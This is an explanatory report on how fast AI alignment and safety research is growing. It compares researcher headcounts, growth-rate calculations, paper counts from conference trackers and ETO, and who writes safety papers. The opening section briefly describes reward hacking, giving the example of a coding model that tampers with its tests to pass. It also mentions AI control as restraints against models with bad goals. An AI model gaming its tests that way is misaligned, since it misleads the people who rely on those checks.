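# How fast AI alignment research is growing, and what speeds or limits it

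## What is being measured, and the arithmetic of growth

AI alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. This is difficult because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's output scores well on a measure that only stands in for what they want. A coding model that earns its score by passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out reward hacking and four other problems: harmful side effects, supervising a system on work that people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety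 and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda.

Most alignment researchers now work on real models. Some study which internal computations produce a model's answers (interpretability). Others design training methods, or build restraints that should hold even if a model has bad goals (AI control). A few researchers still work on the mathematics of idealised agents.

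AI safety includes alignment research as well as work on misuse, robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs), evaluation and governance. Technical safety work studies or changes AI systems, while non-technical safety work covers policy, governance and advocacy. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, whatever the effect on safety. Most published counts measure AI safety, even when people quote them as counts of alignment researchers, and some people who make these counts treat the two terms as synonyms. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) uses both terms for work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

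The count of safety papers can change a great deal depending on how "safety" is defined. One paper from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a large conference on language technology, studied the effects of alignment training. It belongs to a group of papers which found that safety interventions harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classify it as ethics because they reserve "safety" for misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research worldwide, would normally count it as safety because its list of safety topics includes unwanted bias. McAleese gives AI bias as an example of what falls outside safety research.

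These counts disagree, but none of them is wrong. Roytburg and Miller trace the disagreement to two research communities, one that sees alignment as a problem of control and another that sees it as a problem of justice. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and another 1,778 on fairness and discrimination. Counting the fairness papers as safety papers would raise the safety total by 81%.

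### Why people want the number

The usual reason is that the value of one more researcher depends on how many there already are. McAleese puts it as a proportion: work in an area is worth more at the margin the more neglected the area is. One simple model gives that result. Suppose total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, n. Then one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/n, and a newcomer to a field of 100 adds ten times as much as a newcomer to a field of 1,000. (This is the marginal value. Dividing everything a field has achieved by its headcount gives the average, which is higher whenever returns diminish, and people deciding on a career sometimes use it by mistake.)

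*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 people employed by one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, and concludes that each extra person can make a bigger difference.

How neglected the field is depends, though, on whether academics in neighbouring areas count. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) argued that they should, at least in part. Its standard example is robustness: if noise can reliably break a system, that is a safety problem and a capabilities problem at once, and a great many academics work on it. The essay put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and multiplied by the share of their work that bears on long-term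 safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work on capabilities, S the share on short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. With invented values of 90% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the share is 0.95%, or about 855 people out of 90,000. That would have been much larger than the dedicated field of 2020. The essay then discounted such work by 80%, assuming that adjacent research helps less than research aimed at the problem, leaving the equivalent of about 170 people.

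The estimate is proportional to SL, which multiplies both terms and is the quantity people disagree about most. Lowering it from 10% to 1% cuts the 855 academics to 86. One reader of the essay replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else will mostly not solve its core problems. On that view, the narrow headcount is roughly right. The essay argued that the larger figure didn't change the field's priority in any case, since even a generous count left it tiny beside the investment in capabilities.

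Governments, funders and companies also need the growth rate to judge whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities, since it can grow quickly and still fall behind.

### Rough headcounts before 2022

The early figures are guesses by informed people, and McAleese collected several of them. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the field at about 30 researchers in 2017. Vox reported about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. A presentation gave fewer than 100 for technical alignment in 2021. In 2017, 80,000 Hours published an estimate of "fewer than 100 people", which is compatible with Todd's 30 but hardly confirms it.

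Other counts from the same period show how uncertain these numbers are. The 2020 essay counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, with 37 of them known to be full-time. An annual review of the literature covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. A public database called AI Watch listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks. By one count, about 450 of the roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, were working on AI safety in 2021. Either 37 or 450 would therefore have been a defensible estimate of the field's size around 2020.

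Part of the spread in estimates comes from part-time work and hobbyists, so the better counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one. FTEs adjust only for hours. McAleese's "researcher" includes engineers and analysts, and a first-year student working full time counts the same as a full-time supervisor.

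### Growth rates and doubling times

The annual growth rate g is the constant yearly percentage increase that would take a quantity from its first value to its last:

g = (end / start)^(1/years) − 1

Todd said in 2022 that the number of researchers had grown from 30 in 2017 to about 100. The ratio is 3.33 and its fifth root is 1.27, so g is 27% a year. Both numbers come from one person, so they are more likely to use the same definition of a researcher. Combining Vox's 50 for 2020 with the presentation's upper limit of 100 for 2021 would give growth of up to 100% in a year, but all of that could come from the two sources using different definitions.

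The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

McAleese estimated in 2022 that the number of technical researchers was growing 28% a year. McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated 21% for technical FTEs. At 21% the field doubles in 0.693 / 0.191 = 3.6 years; at 28%, in 0.693 / 0.247 = 2.8 years. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives 3.3 and 2.5 years, because it works well only for small rates. The difference between the two growth rates is small over a year or two but large over ten, when 100 people become 673 at 21% and 1,181 at 28%.

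Both of McAleese's rates come from curves fitted to many years of data, so they can differ from the growth rate between two particular years. McAleese's headcounts of about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year. The fitted rate of 21% also reflects the slow decade before 2020. Anyone quoting a growth rate for this field should state the years and method.

Whether safety keeps pace with capabilities depends on both growth rates. If safety work grows at an annual rate s and capabilities work at c, the ratio of safety to capabilities work changes each year by a factor of (1 + s) / (1 + c). For example, if safety grows at 21% and capabilities at 30%, the safety field grows every year, but its size relative to capabilities falls by about 7% a year and halves in just under a decade.

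### Three shapes of growth

A single rate assumes exponential growth, in which the quantity rises by the same percentage each year. Under linear growth it rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage keeps falling. Logistic growth starts out exponential and levels off as it nears a ceiling, K:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀) / N₀) × e^(−rt))

N₀ is the starting value and r is ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At any moment the quantity grows at a rate of r × (1 − N/K), so at half the ceiling it grows half as fast as it would with no ceiling. Each curve in the table starts at 100 people. The exponential and logistic curves use a g of 21%, the linear curve adds 21 people each year, and the logistic ceiling is 1,000 people.

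| Years from start | Exponential | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 259 | 205 | 224 |
| 10 | 673 | 310 | 428 |
| 15 | 1,745 | 415 | 660 |
| 20 | 4,526 | 520 | 834 |

The forecasts differ almost ninefold by year 20, but at year 5 they are within about 26% of one another. That difference is much smaller than the error in a typical headcount. For example, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) gave a central estimate of about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. A few years of such uncertain data are not enough to identify which curve the field is on.

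McAleese found in 2025 that an exponential curve best fitted the growth of the technical field, but a reader objected that the latest points looked more like an S-curve, the shape of logistic growth. McAleese answered that the data stopped in September 2025, so organisations founded later that year were missing. Either could be right, because an incomplete final year looks just like growth levelling off. For non-technical work, McAleese reported both a good straight-line fit and "approximately 30% annual growth". A straight line has no constant percentage growth rate, so the 30% can only be some kind of average, and compounding it forward replaces the linear model with an exponential one.

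### People, papers, money and company effort

Four quantities can stand in for the size of the field. The number of people comes closest to what a person choosing a career wants to know, but the available counts are made by organisation. A reader who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley pointed out that McAleese's 2025 figure of 1,100 counts people working at AI safety organisations. It leaves out researchers who work on safety in places that do not use the label, and it includes some employees of safety organisations who do other work. The reader expected the figure to be too low overall, and McAleese agreed that it was a proxy. 80,000 Hours suspects an undercount for the same reason, so it raises the estimate to "a few thousand".

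Papers are the easiest thing to count over time because they leave a public record that a computer can sort. A count of conference papers misses blog posts, preprints that never reach a conference and work that companies don't publish. It also rises as conferences grow. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so the number of papers on a topic would have nearly tripled even if its share stayed the same. Measuring the safety share, the percentage of all accepted papers that are about safety, corrects for this growth.

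A funding figure may be a commitment, which a funder has promised and may pay out over several years, or spending in one year. Recording a five-year grant of $50 million entirely under the year it was announced makes funding appear to boom. Totals also depend on which work they include. Seb Farquhar's total for the field, published in 2018, was $9.09 million and left out general work on verification, auditing and transparency. Companies pay for safety research out of their own budgets, so grant totals are a poor measure of their spending.

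Company effort (staff, computing power and research output inside the AI developers) may be the largest of the four and is the hardest to see. In 2022 McAleese estimated the number of safety researchers at Google DeepMind partly by counting the names on its safety-tagged publications, which misses anyone who does not publish. The estimate for Anthropic was 15 researchers, with a range of 5 to 40. Some researchers also divide their time between safety and ordinary product work, and outsiders cannot know the split.

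These measures are likely to differ. The number of papers equals the number of people times papers per person, so the growth factors multiply. Likewise, spending equals the number of people times cost per person. Silva and Oduro count 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, which is growth of 107% a year. Including their ethics papers lowers the rate to 48%, so the choice of which papers to count affects the growth rate as well as the total. If the number of researchers had grown at 21% a year over the same period, each would have had to publish, on average, more than fourteen times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. That is hard to believe. More likely, many of the papers come from people whom a list of safety organisations does not include.

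## Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese published the two most detailed counts of AI safety researchers, in 2022 and September 2025. McAleese estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025.

Both counts start from a list of organisations that do AI safety work. McAleese estimates the number of FTEs at each one and adds them up. To get a growth rate, McAleese also records the year each organisation began, calculates a total for every past year, and fits a curve to those totals.

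*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* ranks the sources for its 2022 count by reliability. Web pages that list an organisation's researchers come first, followed by people who work there, the names on its publications, and LinkedIn's employee numbers. The paper gives a low, a central and a high estimate for each organisation (5, 20 and 50 for OpenAI's technical staff). The central estimates add up to 277 for technical work and 86 for non-technical work, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100.

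The range for the technical total, 99 to 558, runs from the sum of the low estimates to the sum of the high ones. If the errors are independent, the range is too wide, because about twenty estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either end. But some errors, such as an overly broad definition of safety work, affect every row in the same way.

The largest row in the 2022 table, "Other", has 80 people. An earlier version had treated the Alignment Forum as an organisation, but a reader noticed that several of its top authors already worked at other organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in about six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. They were independent researchers, students, and participants in training programmes.

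In 2025 McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites. The FTE figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The technical list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* comes to 604 active FTEs, and six organisations account for 210 of them:

- the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (50)
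- Anthropic (40)
- METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do (31)
- Google DeepMind (30)
- Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers (30)
- Goodfire, an interpretability company (29)

McAleese puts the non-technical total at 500, although the published table adds up to 489. The 2025 tables have no low and high figures.

### How large was each organisation in earlier years?

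McAleese needed a figure for every year since 2010 to fit a curve, but the list gives each organisation's size only in 2025. The 2025 analysis therefore assumes that each organisation has always been its 2025 size. For example, the list has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which began in 2010, so the model includes 30 there in 2010.

Assuming that each organisation had its full headcount from its first year makes the early totals too high. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while the model's estimate was about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too many. The assumption also lowers the estimated growth rate. An organisation that grew from 3 people to 30 is counted as 30 from its first year, so the total rises only when someone founds a new organisation.

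In the 2022 model, McAleese assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero, and estimated that the number of researchers grew by 28% a year and the number of organisations by 14%. In the 2025 analysis, researchers grew more slowly than organisations, at 21% a year compared with 24%. The new assumption that organisations stop growing after their first year would tend to produce this reversal.

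The 2025 table is enough to test how much the assumption matters. In the table below, the "constant size" column shows the yearly totals if every organisation had its 2025 size from its first year, and the "steady growth" column shows them if each organisation grew to that size in equal yearly steps. The fitted rates come from a straight line through the logarithms of the yearly totals.

| Technical FTEs | Constant size | Steady growth |
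|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 24 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 185 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Fitted growth per year, 2010–2025 | 21% | 31% |
| Growth per year, 2022–2025 | 16% | 48% |

Assuming each organisation stayed the same size gives annual growth of 21%, matching McAleese's figure. Assuming the same organisations grew steadily gives 31% and a 2015 total of 24 people, which fits the reader's memory much better. The two estimates differ most over the last three years, when annual growth is 16% with constant sizes and 48% with steady growth.

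McAleese's direct count for 2022 was 277, about halfway between the two columns, so neither can be quite right. Apart Research had 4 people in that count but 30 in the constant-size model. The steady-growth model is inaccurate for organisations that expand quickly and then stop, as McAleese pointed out, and for those that shrink.

The constant-size assumption also affects the argument over whether growth has begun to level off. Organisations founded in 2023 add 136 FTEs to the curve, those founded in 2024 add 83, and those founded in 2025 add only 24. Hiring by Anthropic or METR in 2024 and 2025 adds nothing. The curve could therefore flatten at the end even if the field were growing as fast as before.

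### What changed between the two lists

A simpler approach is to compare the two headcounts without the curves. The rounded technical totals give the 26% a year mentioned earlier, and the unrounded totals of 277 and 604 give 30%. These rates are very uncertain, because growth was 3% a year if the true 2022 figure was at the top of McAleese's range and 83% if it was at the bottom.

The two lists also cover different kinds of people, so they aren't directly comparable. Matching the rows of the 2022 and 2025 tables shows where the increase came from.

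| FTEs | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| Change at groups on both lists | +56 | +90 |
| Groups that closed or are no longer listed | −30 | 0 |
| "Other" row, missing from the 2025 list | −80 | −10 |
| Groups founded by 2022 but first listed in 2025 | +143 | +128 |
| Groups founded after 2022 | +238 | +195 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

Most of the field's measured growth came from new organisations. Seventeen technical groups are on both the 2022 and 2025 lists, including one university lab listed under its own name in 2022 and its director's in 2025. Together they grew from 167 FTEs to 223, about 10% a year, and nearly all of the net increase was at Anthropic and Apart Research.

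The 143 FTEs at older groups are harder to interpret because these groups existed in 2022, by McAleese's dates, but weren't on that year's list. They include the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs), David Bau's interpretability group (12), and MATS (20), a programme that trains new researchers. Some of these groups will have grown since 2022, and some of their people were probably in the "Other" row.

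Counting only the named groups, without "Other", puts limits on the error. If the newly listed groups had nobody in 2022, the named groups grew from 197 FTEs to 604, or 45% a year. If the newly listed groups were already at their 2025 size, the named groups grew from 340 to 604, or 21% a year. The headline figures of 26% and 30% are within these limits, so about 30% a year is a reasonable estimate of growth in technical staff between 2022 and 2025. This is noticeably faster than the fitted 21%, which people are more likely to quote.

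### Non-technical staff

The rounded totals for non-technical staff, 100 and 500, imply growth of 71% a year. This figure is much less reliable than the technical one because it depends heavily on what counted as non-technical safety work in 2022.

A critic of the 2022 count argued that the true number was about 55. The critic said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had only a few people working on AI safety, not the 10 McAleese had counted, and that two other groups had no full-time research staff. McAleese removed those two groups and reduced several other estimates. But readers also named people who were missing, so the total fell only from 93 to 86.

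The next table shows growth to 500 FTEs in 2025 from five possible starting points. 80,000 Hours estimated the figure of 151 from the AI Watch database.

| Source of the 2022 figure | FTEs in 2022 | Growth per year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of McAleese's count | 55 | 109% |
| McAleese's 2022 table | 86 | 80% |
| McAleese's rounded total | 100 | 71% |
| 80,000 Hours, from AI Watch | 151 | 49% |
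| Groups on the 2025 list founded by 2022 | 294 | 19% |

The last figure is so low because it again assumes that every older group had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025. The 109% figure is too high because it uses a strict definition for 2022 and a loose one for 2025.

Twelve non-technical groups are on both lists, and they grew from 76 FTEs to 166, or 30% a year. One of them, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, grew from 4 to 25. Someone who works there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on topics relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, and McAleese offered to lower the estimate. If the centre is counted as 6 instead of 25, the twelve groups grew 25% a year.

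The 2025 list also includes organisations with a wider remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society, are listed with 15 FTEs each. Both existed well before 2022, so adding them raised the total without the field having grown.

Other additions are new, and many are in government. Of the 195 FTEs at groups founded after 2022, 85 are at three public bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

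Applying the same limits as for technical staff gives non-technical growth of 34% to 86% a year. The lower end is more likely, because most of the newly listed groups had existed for years by 2022 and must have had some staff. Non-technical work therefore probably grew faster than technical work, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as high as 71%.

McAleese also cites the number of researchers who tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance", which rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025, an increase of at least 88% a year. Researchers choose these tags themselves, though, and some of those 300 were probably doing the same work before the label became popular.

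### How many people the lists miss

The most common objection to the 2025 count is that it is too low. The reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had counted only organisations with a safety label. The reader also said that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, rather than the 10 in McAleese's table, and that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. Only one group on the technical list, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, is listed with a Chinese university.

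McAleese accepted most of this, agreeing that the count would leave out AI researchers who divide their time between safety and other work, and that such people might need an extra category. The reader replied that some academics work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. McAleese also promised to add missing organisations that readers named.

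Another reader was surprised by how few technical safety researchers the table listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese had counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and said many other staff might do some safety work.

The original list overcounted too, because it included Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese called this a mistake and replaced the two rows with a single row of 30, and the technical total fell from 620 to 604. The list also includes people who support research without doing it, because training programmes and shared offices count as organisations.

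One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 data showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 data shows more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been working on safety for years, the current count is probably missing people too, perhaps 50% to 100% as many as it includes. This would put the technical total for 2025 between about 900 and 1,200.

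Part of that revision comes instead from the newer model, which, as McAleese replied, gives organisations their full size from the start and so raises the 2016 total even without any newly found researchers. Comparing the two lists for 2022 avoids most of this problem. The 143 FTEs at groups missing from the first list equal 52% of its total of 277. If the 80 people in the first list's "Other" category all belonged to those groups, the shortfall was 63 FTEs, or 23%. An undercount of 25% to 50% in 2025 would mean about 750 to 900 technical FTEs. That range covers only the kind of organisation that McAleese eventually finds, so it still omits most academics who don't use the safety label.

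80,000 Hours measured how much difference the academics make. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* explains how the organisation arrived at its figure of about 400 in December 2022. It combined three methods:

| Method | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
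| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly reclassified | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

80,000 Hours then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. This gave about 312 technical and 107 governance FTEs. One very high estimate raises a geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average, which would have been 348 for the technical figures.

Including academics more than doubled the count of technical researchers. Comparing 580 for 2022 with McAleese's 604 for 2025 would make it look as if the field had hardly grown in three years.

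The estimate separately counted people in complementary roles, meaning staff who support the research. The mean was 770 FTEs, almost twice the number working directly on the problem, though the 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357. Including support staff can therefore change a count as much as including academics.

80,000 Hours had previously put the total at 300. It warned that the increase to 400 came from an improved estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers.

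### Estimates from 2026

The September 2025 figures appear to be the latest full headcount. The main newer estimate is the "few thousand" from 80,000 Hours, whose article *Loss of control* adds that some of these people focus on dangers other than AI systems seeking power. If the true number were 3,000, McAleese's count of 1,100 would have left out almost two people for every one it included.

That is plausible if academics count. If the field had 580 technical FTEs at the end of 2022 and grew at 26% to 30% a year, it would have about 1,500 to 1,700 by the end of 2026. Adding at least 500 non-technical staff would bring the total to over 2,000. But this relies on Leech's estimate, which had a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848, and assumes that academic work has grown as fast as the specialised organisations.

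The few other figures from 2026 cover only parts of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the safety staff of the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. METR had 35 people in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Business Insider story. Eleven months earlier, McAleese had listed METR at 31 FTEs. That looks like growth of about 13%, but the 35 may include office staff whom McAleese left out, and one organisation is a poor guide to the rest.

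### How to make a better count

A better way to count would be to decide which jobs to include before looking for people. Counts of other parts of the AI workforce have the same difficulty. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (June 2026) notes that existing measures often group together AI-related roles that need very different skills. CSET counts only jobs in AI development and publishes its method for identifying them. A safety count could do the same, with separate totals for researchers, support staff and trainees, and a stated rule for people who spend only part of their time on safety.

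The next step is to find out how large each organisation was in each year. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many websites, so a researcher could often count the staff listed on a team page in 2018 or 2022. This would replace the constant-size and steady-growth assumptions with data. For a large company, the relevant starting date is the year its safety team began. Using that date for Google DeepMind would remove its 30 safety researchers from the 2010 count.

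Each new edition of the count should also revise the earlier totals. If a researcher discovers in 2027 that a group has existed since 2021, its staff belong in every total from 2021 onwards. It would also help to report growth at existing groups separately from growth through new groups, because readers would then not mistake a change in the list for hiring.

To estimate how many people are missing, a researcher could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. It needs two lists of names drawn up in different ways, such as the staff of safety organisations and the authors of safety papers. If one list has A names, the other has B, and M names are on both, then the total is roughly:

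N = (A × B) / M

With 600 names on one list, 500 on the other and 150 on both, the estimate would be 2,000 people. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Staff of safety organisations probably publish more safety papers than other people in the field, so the overlap would be too high and the estimate too low. It would still give a minimum that includes academics, which a list of organisations cannot do. The search would have to cover Chinese names and Chinese-language websites.

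The easiest way to improve the count is to ask the organisations how many researchers they have. One person at the Center for Human-Compatible AI corrected its figure from 10 to 18 in a single comment. If the six largest technical organisations on McAleese's list replied, their answers would cover more than a third of the total.

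## Counting the papers

Staff lists miss academics who publish on safety without joining a safety organisation, but paper counts include their work. Of the three large counts, two show the number of safety papers roughly doubling every year, and the third shows it growing by about 33% a year.

### How the three counts work

A 2026 tracker covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Its makers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 from their titles and abstracts. There were four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

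| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The missing NeurIPS papers make growth in 2026 look slower than it was. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so about 430 of those were probably safety papers. An increase from 430 to 999 in 2026 would be growth of more than 130%.

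Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. They first had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes. Doubtful cases were kept, which left 3,172 safety candidates. A model then scored how central safety was to each candidate, and they dropped the papers where it was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

The agreement between these two counts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both use DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and 59% of the papers in the larger sample come from the tracker's three conferences. If DeepSeek models tend to misjudge some kind of paper, both counts will contain the mistake.

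ETO searched much more widely. Its database has over 280 million scholarly articles, including journal papers and preprints, and it ran its safety classifier on the AI articles that have an English title or abstract. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. The yearly number grew 312% over that period, or about 33% a year. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reports almost the same growth, 315% from 2017 to 2022.

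| Count | Period | Growth in papers per year | Growth in safety share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, three conferences | 2019–2025 | 109% | 62% |
| Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 107% | 67% |
| ETO, all English-language AI research | 2018–2023 | 33% | – |

The two growth columns are consistent. The ten conferences accepted 24% more papers each year, and the share of those papers about safety grew by a factor of 1.67, so the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 2.07 (1.24 × 1.67).

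### Why the growth rates differ

About half of the gap arises because the counts end in different years. ETO's figures stop in 2023, so they miss the jump in safety papers at the conferences, which Silva and Oduro put at 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024. If Silva and Oduro's series also stopped in 2023, its growth rate would fall from 107% a year to 68%, closer to the tracker's rate of 57% from 2020 to 2023.

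Most of the rest probably comes from how ETO defines safety research. It counts research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. That includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment, monitoring, and the testing of deployed systems, but usually excludes research agendas, public policy and privacy. Several of the included topics were already well established in 2018, so their paper counts had less room to multiply. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or 31% a year.

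By their figures, ethics made up between 5% and 7% of accepted papers each year, or about 540 to 750 papers in 2023. Adding the safety papers gives 352 for 2020 and about 700 to 910 for 2023, which is growth of 26% to 37% a year. ETO's 33% is within that range. The match is partly luck, because ETO counts a different set of topics, which includes the robustness of narrow systems and leaves out most privacy work. But it suggests that the counts are compatible, and that safety, a small new area, was growing very quickly beside the larger and older area of ethics.

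The totals depend more on which publications each count includes. Silva and Oduro confirmed 320 safety papers at the ten conferences they covered from 2020 to 2023, while ETO's total for 2018 to 2023 is about 140 times as large.

Even at the same conferences, the number of safety papers counted depends heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge the matches. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the resulting safety papers in their own sample. In their first pass, they had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 32% in general machine learning, 31% in reliability and 10% in ethics. The two teams agreed much more about ethics papers, where the overlap was 81%.

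### Who writes the papers

The tracker's makers also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found at least one link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve.

The number of papers with a link still grew by about 63% a year, from 5 to 150. The number without one grew by 113% a year, from 4 to 804. Both rates are a little low because 2026 is incomplete, and imprecise because they start from only nine papers. The search covered only organisations on a chosen list, and only the affiliations on each paper's first page and the start of the acknowledgements. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share of papers with a link to only about 17%, though including organisations missing from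 the list could raise it further.

Most of the new papers came from people outside safety organisations, which helps to explain how papers could multiply so much faster than those organisations' staff. These people have not necessarily made a career of safety. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors on the safety and ethics papers they studied, and only 22% had more than one paper in the sample. Some of the others were newcomers who had not had time to write a second, but many had probably worked on just one such project.

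The ranking of organisations depends on how the tracker's makers assign credit. If only the organisation that led each paper counts, the top three are the training programme MATS with 48 papers, the Montreal research institute Mila with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. In this count, a mention in the acknowledgements is enough to credit MATS, while a company must have led the work. If any author's affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the second-ranked Long-Term Future Fund in 10.

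ETO's newer data shows which countries authors worked in from 2019 to 2024. ETO counts an article for a country if at least one author belongs to an organisation there.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth over the period | Growth per year | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 11% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 36% | 35.5 |
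| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 19% | 32.3 |

If each country's article count grew at a steady rate, American organisations had about 2,500 articles in 2024 and Chinese ones about 2,100. China would then have overtaken the United States in 2025, even without counting articles that appear only in Chinese. This growth barely shows in McAleese's list of technical safety organisations, which includes only one group at a Chinese university. However, ETO's definition is so broad that few of the Chinese articles may be about alignment.

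Comparing ETO editions can be misleading. The American share was 40% in the edition for 2017 to 2022, 30% in the next and 21% in the latest. The 30% represented about 13,500 of 45,000 articles. The latest edition has only 11,829 American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with the much more productive 2024, so revised data must explain the drop. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for identifying authors' organisations, which lowered some counts, and the removal of a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of publications. The slow American growth in the table is better evidence of a falling share because it comes from a single edition.

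### What the papers are about

Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference counts, followed by attacks on models and alignment training. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check.

| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
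| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
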